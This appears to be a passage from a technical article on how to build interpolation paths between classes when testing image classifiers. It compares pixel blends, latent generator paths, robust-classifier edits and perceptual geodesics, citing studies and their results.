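If one class varies more than the other, the point of greatest sensitivity, where F_cat is at its maximum, shifts from the boundary towards the more variable class. For two equally common normal distributions with means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the maximum is at about 0.81, where the more variable class has a probability of 0.72. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that the shift is small for reasonably concentrated distributions, but it can be large when the variances are very different.

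They tested the theory on a path of 31 images from a 4 to a 9, again in an autoencoder's latent space, using a network with two hidden layers. After training, the neural Fisher information, averaged over ten training runs, was highest near the crossing, and its curve had almost the same shape as that of the cosine distance from their earlier work. This fits the mathematics, because cosine distance over small steps and Fisher information both depend on the square of the change.

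The theory gives no reason to expect the peak on a path of pixel blends to be in any particular place. The integral weights every position by P(x), which is close to zero where real images almost never occur, so a hidden layer's sensitivity at such positions has almost no effect on the loss.

### Building a more realistic path

The simplest realistic path uses a generator g, which turns a code z into a picture. An encoder finds codes z_s and z_t for the two photographs, and the path is

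x(α) = g((1 − α)z_s + αz_t).

With the generator and the two codes fixed, blending the codes in a straight line usually produces images that follow a curve through pixel space. The path starts and ends at reconstructions of the original photographs, and the reconstruction g(z_s) may lose details of x_s such as a collar, a whisker or the texture of the fur. Before using the path, a tester should check that the classifier gives both reconstructions the same labels as the originals, with similar logits.

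The generator's training data also affect the result. If most of the dogs in its training images were outdoors and most of the cats indoors, the background may turn to grass as the cat turns into a dog, and the classifier could then change its label because of the grass. A generator trained on the classifier's data is likely to have the same gaps, so unusual animals that might expose an error may never appear on the path.

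A third class can appear between the first and last even when the images look reasonable. *xGEMs* (2018) used a variational autoencoder, a generator with a latent space, to change a handwritten 5 into a 7. The procedure followed the classifier's output through latent space instead of moving toward a second image. The classifier's label went from 5 to 8 and then to 7, although the images in between already looked like a 7 to people. The 8 was therefore a classifier error, whereas in the blends of Guo and colleagues, a superimposed 1 and 5 did look like an 8.

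A second approach needs no generator. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the features of adversarially trained classifiers can produce clean interpolations between classes, similar to those from GANs. The tester starts with the source photograph and adjusts its pixels to raise such a classifier's score for the target class. Because the new picture is an altered copy of the source, the pose and background can stay much the same. Blending the two pixel by pixel can therefore avoid a double exposure, but the path no longer ends at a photograph the tester chose.

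This path changes the features that the robust classifier uses to separate the classes, which may not be the ones that the classifier under test uses. Tsipras and colleagues give a simple example in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each only weakly related to it. Together the weak features allow an accuracy above 99%, but an attacker can reverse their combined effect by shifting each one slightly. An ordinary classifier relies on the weak features, while a robust one uses the strong feature and reaches only 95% accuracy. A path built with the robust classifier may therefore leave the weak features unchanged, and an ordinary classifier could still output "cat" when the picture already looks like a dog.

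Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, combine a generator with a robust network. A geodesic is the shortest route between two points under some measure of distance, and here a robust network supplies the measure. If h_k is the list of values in its layer k and w_k is that layer's weight, the method adjusts the codes z_i along the path to minimise a sum proportional to

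Σ_i Σ_k w_k ‖h_k(g(z_{i+1})) − h_k(g(z_i))‖².

Squaring the differences favours even steps, because changes of 1 and 3 add 10 to the sum while two changes of 2 add only 8. The first stage keeps both end codes fixed. The second lets the target end move closer to the source as long as its predicted class stays the same, so a tester comparing two chosen photographs should stop after the first.

Zaher and colleagues compared paths through the latent space of a GAN trained on animal faces. The average perceptual difference between neighbouring images was 0.07 on their geodesic path, compared with 0.51 on a straight latent path between the same endpoints. Because the average step is the total length divided by the number of steps, this shows that the geodesic is shorter under the perceptual measure, but not that its steps are even. In example images, straight latent paths had warped shapes and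 ambiguous animals in the middle, while the geodesics looked more natural.

Their experiments also show that an image can come from a generator and receive the target label but still not look much like the target class. Four earlier methods that search a latent space changed the classifier's label for 92% to 98% of images. Zaher and colleagues then scored whether the altered images lay among real images of the target class, with a positive score meaning that they did. The four methods scored −0.48, −0.14, 0.03 and 0.05, and their own method scored 0.74. The score uses robust features, as their method does, which probably gives their method an advantage.

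Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that the robust network's measure of distance becomes less reliable over large changes and on paths with too few steps. The network was trained on changes of up to 3 in Euclidean distance, but two 224×224 photographs with a root-mean-square difference of 0.3 are about 116 apart, so a ten-step path between them must move at least 11.6 per step on average.

| Path | What stays fixed | What can distort the result |
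|---|---|---|
| Straight line in pixel space | Both photographs, and the pixel distance per step | Overlapping edges and lost contrast |
| Straight line in latent space | The generator and both reconstructions | Poor reconstructions and gaps in the generator's training data |
| Image optimised against a robust classifier | The source photograph | Features that the robust classifier ignores |
| Perceptual geodesic, first stage | The generator, both reconstructions and the robust network | The generator's faults and the robust network's measure of distance |

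### When no realistic route turns up

Sometimes a method can reach the target class only by producing unrealistic data. In *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026) found this with sensor-glove recordings, not images. Each recording tracked 20 finger-joint angles over time. The 34 volunteers made six kinds of movement, such as opening a clothes peg, touching each fingertip with the thumb and turning a cube. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of the 15 pairs of movements, and the classifiers averaged 97% accuracy.

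They then edited typical recordings of one movement to make the classifier predict another. Two methods, which the researchers group as gradient-based, changed the signal directly using gradients or a learned decomposition. Two others replaced parts of the recording with pieces of real recordings of the target movement. The gradient-based methods succeeded in 84% and 83% of attempts, and the replacement methods in 19% and 30%.

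The gap was widest for some of the most dissimilar movements. Between the clothes peg and the fingertip touch, the replacement methods succeeded in 0% and 2% of attempts, and the gradient-based methods in 80% and 53%. But the gradient-based methods had crossed the boundary by leaving the range of realistic movements. Between the clothes peg and one of the cube rotations, successful edits by one gradient-based method were at a distance of about 50 from typical target recordings, compared with about 6 for one replacement method, on a scale that accounts for normal variation.

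The replacement methods failed, but they tried only a limited set of substitutions, so a realistic route may still exist. Edits made from pieces of real recordings can also be unrealistic. In one example, a replacement method produced finger movements that no human hand could make, and still failed to change the label. The study also judged finished edits instead of following the output along a path. Its main lesson for image paths is to report success at changing the label together with a measure of how realistic the result is.

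Zaidi and colleagues also suggest that the pairs their classifiers separated most accurately were among the hardest to cross realistically. The rank correlation was only −0.37 over 15 pairs (p = 0.18), so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing between the paths

Straight-line interpolation in pixel space is enough for studying how a classifier responds to particular inputs. It suits comparing several classifiers on identical images, testing whether a decision region is convex, and testing systems that will encounter reflections or cross-fades. It also needs no second model whose faults could affect the result. Claims about how a classifier tells real cats from real dogs need a realistic path, as do comparisons with the point at which people stop seeing a cat.

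Running both the pixel and latent paths between the same photographs is better still, but their crossing points are not directly comparable. At α = 0.6, the pixel blend is 60% target, while the latent path has covered 60% of the distance between two codes, and the resulting image could look like almost any mixture. It is safer to compare the number of crossings, the classes in between and the ranking of several classifiers.

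If "fox" appears between cats and dogs on both kinds of path, overlapping edges probably don't fully explain it. If it appears only on the pixel line, blending probably caused it. If it appears with one generator but not another, the choice of generator is part of the cause.

When the classifier outputs "fox" only on the realistic path, the tester should show those images to people without naming the classes. If they see a fox, the generator has produced one and the classifier's answer is reasonable. If they see a cat or a dog, the classifier has misclassified an image that people can recognise.
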